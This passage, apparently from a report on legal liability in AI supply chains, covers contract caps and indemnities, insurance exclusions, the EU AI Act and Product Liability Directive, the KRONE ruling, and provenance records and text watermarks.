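Companies in the middle of the chain often pass such warnings on, which they can do without checking anything themselves. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's wording for customers who use its models through Amazon. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind the vendor's customers to Anthropic's terms.

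Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud promise to cover business customers' losses if somebody sues over copyright or other intellectual property in the output. This indemnity does not help a newspaper that prints an invented accusation. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the indemnity if it has modified the output or used it in combination with another company's product. Read literally, these terms mean that an editor who corrects a false sentence may give up the newspaper's indemnity for that text.

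Providers have a reasonable argument for covering copyright but not accuracy. The provider chose the training data, so it knows more than its customers about the risk of copying. But the harm from a false sentence depends on what the customer does with it. A wrong number might do little harm in a pub quiz and serious harm in a course of medication, and the provider charges the same for both uses.

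Even the copyright indemnity a vendor gets from its model provider may not extend to the vendor's own customers. Jasper treats output as the customer's property, and the customer must defend Jasper if someone claims that the output infringes copyright or invades their privacy.

Jasper's agreement does make the company responsible for its service providers' work as if it were its own, so a customer can complain to Jasper even if the fault lies further up the chain. The 12-month limit still applies.

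### How a $400,000 loss divides along the chain

Imagine that a newspaper falsely calls a local builder a convicted fraudster, and that the settlement and legal fees cost it $400,000. It bought the article from a syndicator, which had used a vendor's writing tool, which ran on a provider's model. Each contract has a liability cap, the most that one party can make the other pay, equal to a year's fees. The syndicator's cap is $60,000, the vendor's is $12,000 and the model provider's is $2,400. If every company pays up to its cap, the loss divides like this:

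| Party | Pays out | Recovers from its supplier | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | $400,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Syndicator | $60,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Vendor | $12,000 | $2,400 | $9,600 |
| Model provider | $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 |

The newspaper bears 85% of the loss and the model provider 0.6%. Liability caps are tied to fees, which get smaller further up the chain because each company buys only one input to its product from the company above it.

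The newspaper could easily recover less. It would first have to show that the syndicator broke a promise, and the syndicator may not have broken one if it never promised accuracy. Contracts like Anthropic's and OpenAI's also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and lawyers could argue about whether a settlement with a builder is an indirect loss. OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), but a single invented accusation would be weak evidence of either.

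The caps also affect what each company has reason to fix. If the model provider could have spent $10,000 to prevent the accusation, doing so would have saved the four companies $400,000 in total, but the provider itself only $2,400. Based on its contracts alone, the improvement would be worth making only if the provider expected it to prevent at least five such losses. The provider may still make it to keep customers or to avoid being sued by people like the builder.

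A cap on liability can be reasonable. A provider that charges $200 a month cannot take on a $400,000 risk for every customer without raising its prices a great deal, and most customers will never print anything about a builder.

### Insurance that leaves out AI

The newspaper's insurer may not pay the remaining $340,000, because some insurers have started to exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Newspapers usually insure against defamation separately, but without the exclusion a general policy might have covered a claim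 by a reader who fell ill after following the advice about beans.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for professional liability policies and for those that protect company directors. It extends to a policyholder's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. The Chicago Sun-Times could not have avoided this exclusion by showing that it did not know a chatbot had supplied its summer reading list.

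These exclusions are optional, so insurers could treat two newspapers with the same loss differently. They may also discourage newspapers from keeping good records. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a newspaper that never asked its suppliers about AI might have a better chance of being paid than one that asked and kept the replies.

Insurers have good reason to worry about errors that travel through a supply chain, because one error can cause many claims at once. If 60 newspapers each face a separate 5% risk of losing $5,000, about three will have a claim, and an insurer can plan for $15,000. If all 60 print the same supplement, the average is still $15,000, but the insurer will usually pay nothing and occasionally pay $300,000. A fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week.

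Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. A chatbot that gave wrong answers to 5% of customers during the assessment could keep doing so without triggering a payout.

### Where to check a supplement sold to 60 newspapers

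Liability caps and insurance determine who bears the loss after an error. A check can prevent the loss, but its cost depends heavily on who does it.

Suppose a syndicator sells one supplement to 60 newspapers, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a serious error, which would cost each newspaper $5,000. An editor can check the supplement for $80 and will catch 90% of such errors. With no check, the expected loss is 5% of $300,000, or $15,000. One check by the syndicator reduces the expected loss to $1,500 and costs $80. Separate checks by all 60 newspapers reduce it by the same amount but cost $4,800.

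| Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Syndicator | $80 | $1,500 | $1,580 |
| Every newspaper | $4,800 | $1,500 | $6,300 |
| Syndicator and every newspaper | $4,880 | $150 | $5,030 |

Once the syndicator has checked, the newspapers would spend another $4,800 checking again to avoid $1,350 of losses. Even that saving is optimistic, because it depends on newspaper editors being just as good at spotting the errors the syndicator missed, and an error that looked plausible to the first editor will often look plausible to the second.

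Whether a single newspaper should check the supplement depends on how likely it is that the syndicator already has. If nobody has checked it, an $80 check saves the newspaper $225 on average. If the syndicator has, the check saves only $22.50. The newspaper should therefore do its own check unless it is at least 72% confident that the syndicator has done one. The owner of the Sun-Times had no evidence to justify that much confidence.

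One newspaper could also check the supplement and send its findings to the other 59. This would cost barely more than a check by the syndicator, but a newspaper doesn't know who the other buyers are.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and act on the comparison.

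In the supplement example, that party is the syndicator. A freelance writer could check the facts for even less while writing, as Marco Buscaglia could have done with his reading list. But a writer on a small fee cannot pay $300,000, so most of that liability could not be collected. The syndicator also sets the fee and the deadline, and it can test a writer's work before assigning more.

The syndicator may still not check. If its contracts leave the whole loss with the newspapers, a check costs it $80 and saves it nothing. The newspapers would gain $13,500 from that check and should be glad to pay for it, but they cannot tell whether a supplement was checked until a reader finds a mistake. A syndicator that pays for checking can therefore lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't.

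A very small liability would change this. A check lowers the chance of printing a serious error by 4.5 percentage points. If the syndicator had to refund each newspaper $30 after such an error, the check would save the syndicator $81 on average, just more than it costs. Each newspaper would still lose $4,970, so the refund would cover little of the loss, but it would be enough to get the supplement checked. The refund would have to be about $300 if only one newspaper in ten claimed it, and higher still if a useful check required a full-time fact-checker.

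Which party can prevent an error most cheaply depends on the error. Workday can test once whether its Candidate Skills Match tool scores older applicants lower, and thousands of employers could use the result. But if an employer rejects everyone who won't relocate, only that employer knows whether the job requires relocation.

### Whether deployers, vendors or everyone should be liable

One advantage of making the deployer liable is that the injured person can usually find it, as Jake Moffatt could find Air Canada. The deployer also chose to use the system and knows what people will rely on it for. The main objection is that if a supplier was at fault, the deployer may recover very little from it, as the newspaper did in the first example, and may be unable to fix the fault on its own.

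There is a good case for holding a vendor liable when the same fault in its product affects many customers. The vendor can correct the fault once, whereas 60 newspapers or 11,500 employers would each have to discover it. But a vendor cannot see everything its customers do. If it had to pay for every misuse, it would have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, and customers might take less care because the vendor would pay.

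Under joint and several liability, the builder could collect the whole $400,000 from any liable company, even if the others had gone bankrupt. The usual objection is that he will pursue the richest company, even if another could have prevented the error more cheaply.

Contracts can also undo the result. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required customers to cover third parties' claims related to their applications, and its liability cap did not apply to that duty. If the builder collected $400,000 from a model provider whose contract had such a clause, the provider could demand the money from the vendor of the writing tool, which might then owe the full amount after expecting to lose $9,600.

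For most of the errors described so far, the best starting point is to make the deployer answer to the injured person and let it recover from whichever supplier should have caught the error. The injured person then knows whom to claim against, and the cost can still reach the party that could have prevented the error most cheaply. This works only if the deployer's contracts let it recover a substantial part of what it pays.

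### Clauses that a buyer can ask for

A local newspaper cannot get a model provider to change its terms. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, points out that critics of standard contracts may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate each contract separately in supply chains that keep changing. The newspaper has a better chance of negotiating terms with the syndicator, which it deals with directly and which wants to keep its business.

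A buyer could start by asking the syndicator to disclose which AI tools it used and for which tasks. The syndicator should have to update its answer at delivery, because plans change. Deloitte's team, for example, turned to two unapproved tools just before it delivered the Australian report. Disclosure probably works better if the contract allows some uses of AI, because a complete ban like King Features' gives a writer who has used a chatbot a strong reason to keep quiet.

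A warranty is most useful if someone can test it. An assurance that people wrote the text, like the one Sports Illustrated's publisher described, does not show that the text is accurate. A syndicator could instead warrant that an editor has confirmed that every book, person and quotation in a supplement is real. The contract could set a fixed refund for any breach, so the newspaper would not have to prove how many readers it had lost.

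The newspaper also needs a right to audit, which can cost very little to use. Ten of the 15 titles on the "Heat Index" reading list were false. An editor who picked two at random and looked them up would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one false title. A newspaper that did this with every supplement would soon learn which syndicators check their work. Spot checks are much less effective when the only error is one wrong number in 20 pages.

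The syndicator should have to put the same duties into its contracts with writers and software vendors, and it needs to enforce them. Brown compares AI supply chains with the gold trade. In 2021 Brazilian police found that companies had been illegally mining gold on Indigenous land, and some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles. The technology companies that may have used it already had codes of conduct for suppliers. Brown concludes that companies need incentives to adopt good sourcing standards. A refund that the syndicator can reclaim from its own supplier would be one such incentive.

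Finally, the contract should name a person who can correct an error and should set a deadline for the correction. A syndicator's contact person should also have to warn every other buyer. The contract should say how long each company keeps its records, including after the contract ends. Under OpenAI's current terms, according to ConductAtlas, the company deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the customer has agreed otherwise. A vendor that cancels its account after a scandal could therefore lose the evidence of what went wrong.

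### Model clauses for public buyers

Governments have more bargaining power than a newspaper, and some have written their own contract clauses. The European Union's model clauses for buying AI developed from a set written by the city of Amsterdam in 2018. A group of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission published an updated version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The clauses are voluntary for public bodies.

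Under the full set of model clauses, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet many requirements of the EU AI Act, including those on record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The buyer also gets a right to audit, and the supplier must help the buyer explain to people how the system reached a particular result. If an agency's software turned someone down, that person could question the agency, and the agency could require the supplier to help it answer. But the clauses leave the buyer and supplier to negotiate liability, so an agency could adopt all of them and still accept a liability cap of 12 months' fees.

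In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, rewrote its proposed AI clause several times in 2026. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made a contractor responsible for ensuring that any company whose AI it used followed the clause, even if that company had no contract with the government. Within 30 days of winning the work, the contractor had to disclose every AI system it used. It also had to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI supplier and let the government test the system at any time.

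Industry objected to that draft, and in June GSA proposed a narrower one. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft divided the supply chain into four roles: the developer that trains a model, the operator that runs it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own duties, which the main contractor had to write into its subcontracts. If New York City had used this scheme for its business chatbot, OpenAI would have been the developer and Microsoft the operator, and a contractor such as EY might have been the integrator. A complaint about a wrong answer on tips could then have gone to the integrator, which was responsible for adapting the model to the city's rules.

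The June draft exempted AI that was "incidental to the primary purpose" of what the government was buying, but did not define the phrase. A consultancy in Deloitte's position could argue that tidying footnotes was incidental to reviewing a welfare system. If that argument succeeded, the clause would not cover the use of AI that Deloitte blamed for its invented references.

GSA issued the final clause around the end of September as a departure from its usual regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and included changes that some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the part that gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to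 the new model and a chance to test it. This is useful because a new model can make different mistakes, so a buyer that tested only the old one may not know what to look for.

### People outside the contract

All these clauses are limited because a contract generally binds only the parties to it. The reader who fell ill after eating the beans cannot enforce a warranty that the syndicator gave the newspaper, and she has no audit rights. Some legal systems, including English law since 1999, let the parties give rights to an outsider, but a company has little reason to let more people sue it.

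The same rule protects her from terms she never accepted. Jasper's agreement excludes liability for some losses "to any third party", but a reader who has not signed it has not given up any claim. If a court found that the model provider owed her a duty of care, the provider could not use its contract with the vendor to cap her damages at $2,400. The EU's revised product liability rules will expressly forbid companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person.

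## European rules that assign duties along the chain

Two European Union laws impose obligations that supplier contracts usually leave out. The AI Act gives companies duties that apply before anything goes wrong, and regulators enforce them. The new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, including from companies they have never dealt with.

### The four roles in the AI Act

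Suppose an Austrian supermarket chain screens job applicants with a tool made by an American vendor. A Dutch company brings the tool to the European market, and an Austrian reseller supplies it to the supermarket. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* give each of the four companies a different role.

| Role | Who holds it | In this chain |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name | The American vendor |
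| Importer | An EU company that places on the EU market a system bearing the name of a company from outside | The Dutch company |
| Distributor | Any other company in the chain that makes the system available in the EU | The Austrian reseller |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | The supermarket |

The provider has the most duties. If the system is high-risk, the provider must keep technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A deployer has lighter duties, such as monitoring the system and following the provider's instructions, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

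If the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, that company has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines.

The definition of a deployer also leaves out some organisations that pass AI errors on to the public. A freelance writer who uses a chatbot for work is a deployer, but a European newspaper that printed the writer's finished pages, as the Chicago Sun-Times did, probably would not be, because it never used the chatbot under its own authority. Writing a reading list is not a high-risk use, so the Act would impose little beyond some labelling duties on anyone in that chain.

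### When a customer becomes the provider

The supermarket starts as a deployer, but it can turn into the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes amendments made in 2026, gives three ways this can happen:

- The supermarket puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
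- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

If the supermarket renames the screening tool "Fresh Start" and puts its own logo on it, the supermarket becomes the provider of Fresh Start, even though it wrote none of the software. The American vendor stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must still give the supermarket enough technical documentation to check that the tool complies, disclose the tool's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide access for testing.

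This rule suits the applicant, who sees only the supermarket's name and can now complain to a company that has to know how the tool works. It is less efficient for everyone else, because if 40 employers each put their own name on the same tool, all 40 become responsible for showing that it complies, though the vendor could do the work once. Article 25 lets companies allocate the duties differently by contract. The supermarket could pay the vendor to keep doing the assessment, but an applicant would not normally see that contract.

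It is also unclear how much branding makes an employer a provider. Many employers put their logo on an application form that a vendor runs. If that counted as putting their name on the system, a large share of employers would become providers without noticing. The European Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

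A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The supermarket would remain a deployer if it moved a slider that the vendor supplied for adjusting the tool. It could become the provider if it retrained the tool on the records of its own long-serving staff, because the retrained tool might treat older or younger applicants differently from the version the vendor tested.

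The third route matters to employers that never bought a hiring tool. Suppose a supermarket manager uploads 300 applications to a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The supermarket has probably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and become its provider. The chatbot's maker would normally have to supply documentation and access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Without that help, the supermarket would have duties it could not realistically meet, which is a good reason not to rank applicants this way.

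Terms of service that exclude high-risk uses may not protect the chatbot's maker. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising and sales material. Under draft Commission guidelines described by datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company cannot rely on that exclusion if its examples promote high-risk uses. If the maker advertises the chatbot as a way to shortlist candidates, the system may count as high-risk from the start, and the maker would be its provider.

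### What suppliers must put in writing

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the American vendor built its screening tool on another company's model, the two companies would need such an agreement.

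This is a change from model providers' standard terms, because the vendor will be able to argue that the law requires the model's maker to help. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list by name. The European Union also made it possible to fine companies that fail to cooperate with a new provider or to make a required written agreement. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies don't have to use them.

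The agreement doesn't have to cover money, so it can leave a liability cap in place. The duty is also a poor fit for freely downloadable models. Article 25 exempts tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. Read literally, it requires the maker of a freely downloadable general-purpose model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies the maker has never heard of.

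### When the high-risk duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applied as of December 2026. They were due to begin for hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July. The final dates are 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

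In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers explained that they delayed the rules because the national authorities that would supervise companies were late, as were the technical standards that companies need to comply. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the arrival of those standards, but the Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates.

Many existing tools will stay exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that sells one copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to new employers in 2029 if it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Vendors of online software change their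 products often, so the exemption may not last long for them, but it gives them a reason to avoid a major redesign, including one that would make the tool fairer.

Even when the duties apply, a breach will not by itself get a rejected applicant any money. Fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget, and an injured person has to claim compensation under a liability law.

### Whom an injured person can sue

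The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old directive covers products placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

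Under product liability rules, the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether it runs on a device or customers use it over the internet. The directive's explanatory recitals classify companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

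The invented newspaper article about beans gave a heating time that was too short. Suppose the same wrong time comes from a home canning machine whose AI software sets the heating time. The owner, who lives in Vienna, eats the beans and falls ill. An American company made the machine, a Belgian company imported it, and a third company wrote the software.

| Company | When the owner can claim against it |
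|---|---|
| The machine's manufacturer | If the machine was defective, even if the fault came from a component it had built in |
| The software company | If its software made the machine defective and the manufacturer had built it in or agreed to its use |
| A company that put its own name on the machine | On the same terms as the manufacturer |
| A company that substantially modified the machine without the manufacturer's consent and then supplied it | On the same terms as the manufacturer, unless the fault lay in a part it had not affected |
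| The importer, and any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| A warehousing and delivery company | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| The shop or another distributor | If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one or its own supplier within a month |

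The owner can sue the American manufacturer, the software company and the Belgian importer together, or choose whichever is easiest to reach. Only the delivery company and the distributors are fallbacks.

If the software company had built on another firm's AI model, the owner could in principle sue that firm too, as the maker of a defective component, even if she had no contract with it. The firm could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the machine's design or the manufacturer's instructions.

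### The distributor's month

Suppose the machine carries an unfamiliar brand name and no address, and the owner cannot find out who imported it. She can ask the shop to identify a liable company in the EU or the distributor that supplied the shop. If the shop identifies neither within a month, it becomes liable itself.

The shop can avoid this by naming its wholesaler, and the owner then asks the wholesaler the same question. With three distributors in the chain, she might wait three months. But each distributor needs to know only the company it bought from, which nearly any business can find in its invoices. The rule therefore works despite the accountability horizon, because nobody has to see the whole chain. It also discourages shops from buying from suppliers they might not be able to name later.

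An online marketplace has the same duty only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the seller.

The time limit for suing also allows for hidden suppliers. The owner has three years from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

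### Evidence and presumptions

The owner will struggle to prove what went wrong inside the software. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court can also make the company present technical material in an understandable form and compile new documents from its data. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

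If a company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the owner establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if that defect typically causes such illnesses.

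If a case is especially technical and the owner still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its cause after disclosure, the court must presume either one if she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

These rules would not solve every problem the applicants suing Workday have faced. The new directive leaves legal privilege intact, so a company could still try to withhold tests that its lawyers had commissioned. It also does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so the owner would do best to sue both the software company and the manufacturer, since each would then have to disclose what it holds.

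The postponement of the AI Act may matter here too. If the law required a product to keep a log, a missing log can lead to a presumption that the product was defective. Until the Act's high-risk duties begin, claimants will have fewer breaches to cite.

### What contracts and warnings can still do

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so if the owner's hospital costs and lost wages come to €40,000, she can collect all of it from the Belgian importer. The importer cannot reduce the sum by showing that somebody else contributed to the accident, though a court may reduce it if the owner was partly at fault.

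No company can use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. Contracts can affect how the companies later divide the compensation among themselves, because the directive leaves most of that to national law. A liability cap in the software company's contract could therefore leave the manufacturer with most of the cost. A small software company can even have its customer agree by contract not to recover any of the money from it.

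Warnings help manufacturers much less than they helped OpenAI defend itself against Mark Walters. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe just by warning people. It also remains liable for harm from unexpected behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop such behaviour, and for faults introduced by an update after the sale if it controlled the update.

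### The horseradish ruling

The reader who followed the newspaper's advice on beans is in a much weaker position than the owner of the canning machine, and a real case shows why. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung printed a herbal expert's column on treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The column gave the time to leave it on the skin as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A woman kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and took it off only when a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain.

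She sued the publisher under product liability law and lost in two Austrian courts. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether a newspaper containing such advice was a defective product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that it was not, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only the medium that carried it. The mistake concerned horseradish, not how the newspaper itself was presented or used. The court ruled out no-fault liability for the publisher, the printer and the author, but left open claims on other grounds, such as carelessness.

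*Product Liability for Information products?*, a comment in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the court's result but not with all its arguments. The result is hard on the woman, who followed the newspaper's advice exactly, but the opposite rule would have made every publisher liable for injuries from any wrong fact, however carefully its editors had checked it.

The ruling interpreted the 1985 directive, but the recitals of the new directive also exclude information from the meaning of "product", and give the content of media files and e-books as examples. A newspaper that prints a wrong heating time is therefore no more liable under the new directive than Kronen-Zeitung was under the old one, whether a person or a chatbot supplied the figure.

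The outcome is less clear if the reader gets the heating time directly from a chatbot. A claimant could argue that the chatbot is a product because it is software, and that a product that gives dangerous instructions is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The company could reply that the program ran as designed and that the harm came from information about beans, just as the woman's injury came from information about horseradish.

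The company's reply is stronger for a general chatbot than for an app sold to calculate safe heating times, because the app's whole function is to give a safe number. A court could reasonably treat a wrong number from the app as a defect in the software. The directive's text doesn't settle either case, so courts will have to decide.

### Losses outside the directive

The new directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for work, and the loss of data that was not used for work. Individuals can claim for their own losses, but companies cannot.

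Almost none of the real losses described so far would qualify. Derek Mobley alleges discrimination, which the recitals exclude along with privacy violations and purely financial loss. Jake Moffatt's loss was purely financial, the price difference on two airline tickets. Wolf River Electric says it lost contracts, and it is a company. A European in any of these positions would have to rely on other laws, which usually require the claimant to prove that someone was at fault.

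### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second law for such cases in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of a claim but made it easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example that the directive would have made it easier for a job applicant to sue over discrimination by an AI tool.

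In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, called the plan to withdraw it a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported. He argued that companies and injured people would now face different rules in each of the 27 member states, according to ECA Maastricht's *EU drops AI Liability Directive*. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the same political group who considered the proposal flawed and unnecessary, welcomed the withdrawal. The Parliament's consumer protection committee had also called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

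The committee's point about timing was reasonable, since the EU had only just adopted the Product Liability Directive and nobody had yet used it. But the directive does not cover discrimination claims, so experience with it will provide little evidence about them.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would itself have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Member states write their own laws to carry out a directive, and those laws can differ. But without a directive, they keep their existing rules, which can also differ. Her argument is a better case for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, than for having no common rules.

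Supporters of the proposal blamed the Commission's withdrawal of it on pressure from the technology industry, while a Commission official said the main reason was the difficulty of the subject, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The announcement came just after the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

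### Why the injured person's country still matters

The Product Liability Directive also depends on national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026 and report to the Commission. An injured person generally cannot sue a company under a directive alone. If Austria missed the deadline, the canning machine's owner would have to rely on the country's older product liability law and ask the judge to interpret it, as far as that law's wording allows, in line with the new directive.

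Countries can also differ on one defence that could be important for AI. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific types of product. If the fault in the canning machine's software was impossible to find, whether the machine's owner wins could depend on the country.

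## Records and labels that show where an output came from

A provenance record stays with an output and shows who or what made it, with which tools, and who changed or checked it. It helps an injured person find out which companies made the thing that hurt her, which she must know to use liability law. It also helps a newspaper that wants a refund from its syndicator show what the syndicator did or failed to do. Since August 2026, European and Californian laws have required many AI companies to attach a very basic version of this record to their systems' outputs.

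### How Content Credentials work

The best-known standard for such records is Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include technology and media companies. Suppose a syndicator exports a finished supplement as a PDF:

1. The layout program records a series of statements about the file, such as who wrote it, when, and what edits they made.
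2. The program calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If somebody later changes one letter in the PDF, the hash will no longer match.
3. The program bundles the statements with the hash and signs the bundle with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.
4. When a newspaper opens the PDF, its software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

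Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, trust depends on the signer's identity. A trusted time-stamp lets software confirm years later that the signer's certificate was valid on the day of signing. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for the companies that issue those time-stamps (C2PA, 2025).

A valid signature proves that the key's owner made these statements and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the statements or the file's contents are true. King Features could have signed the "Heat Index" supplement with its ten invented books, and the signature would have been valid.

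The signature usually belongs to a program or a company, which may have little information about what the writer and editor did. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, a companion standard, lets a named person or organisation sign particular statements in the record. An editor could sign the statement that she looked up every book, without vouching for the writer's statement about his tools.

### Why copied text loses its record

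Content Credentials are attached to a file, so a writer who copies a list from a chatbot into an email copies the words without the record. In the voluntary European *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) accept that free-form text cannot carry such data and rely on watermarks for it instead.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. In one simple design, the model secretly splits its vocabulary in half before each word and slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves. A detector with the secret key can count these words. Ordinary text would reach 130 less than once in 10,000 tries, so a count that high is strong evidence of a watermark. In 40 words, the same proportion is 26, which ordinary text would reach about once in 25 tries, so a newspaper that accused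 writers on that evidence would soon accuse an innocent one.

The code therefore exempts very short text. It requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), while accepting that the watermark may be less reliable than in a very long text. Reading lists are particularly hard to watermark because a model recommending *Dandelion Wine* can't vary the words in the title. Rewriting the text can destroy a watermark, although copying and pasting preserves it.

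A model provider can also keep a log of its outputs and search it for a disputed passage. A log might have shown whether ChatGPT or Claude invented the books in "Heat Index". But Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional, restrict it to outputs and require companies to delete the logs once they have served their purpose. A log of outputs alone could not show whether the writer had asked for real books. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records of how a system ran from records of how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The decision not to have an editor read the supplement would appear only in the second kind, and only if someone had recorded it.

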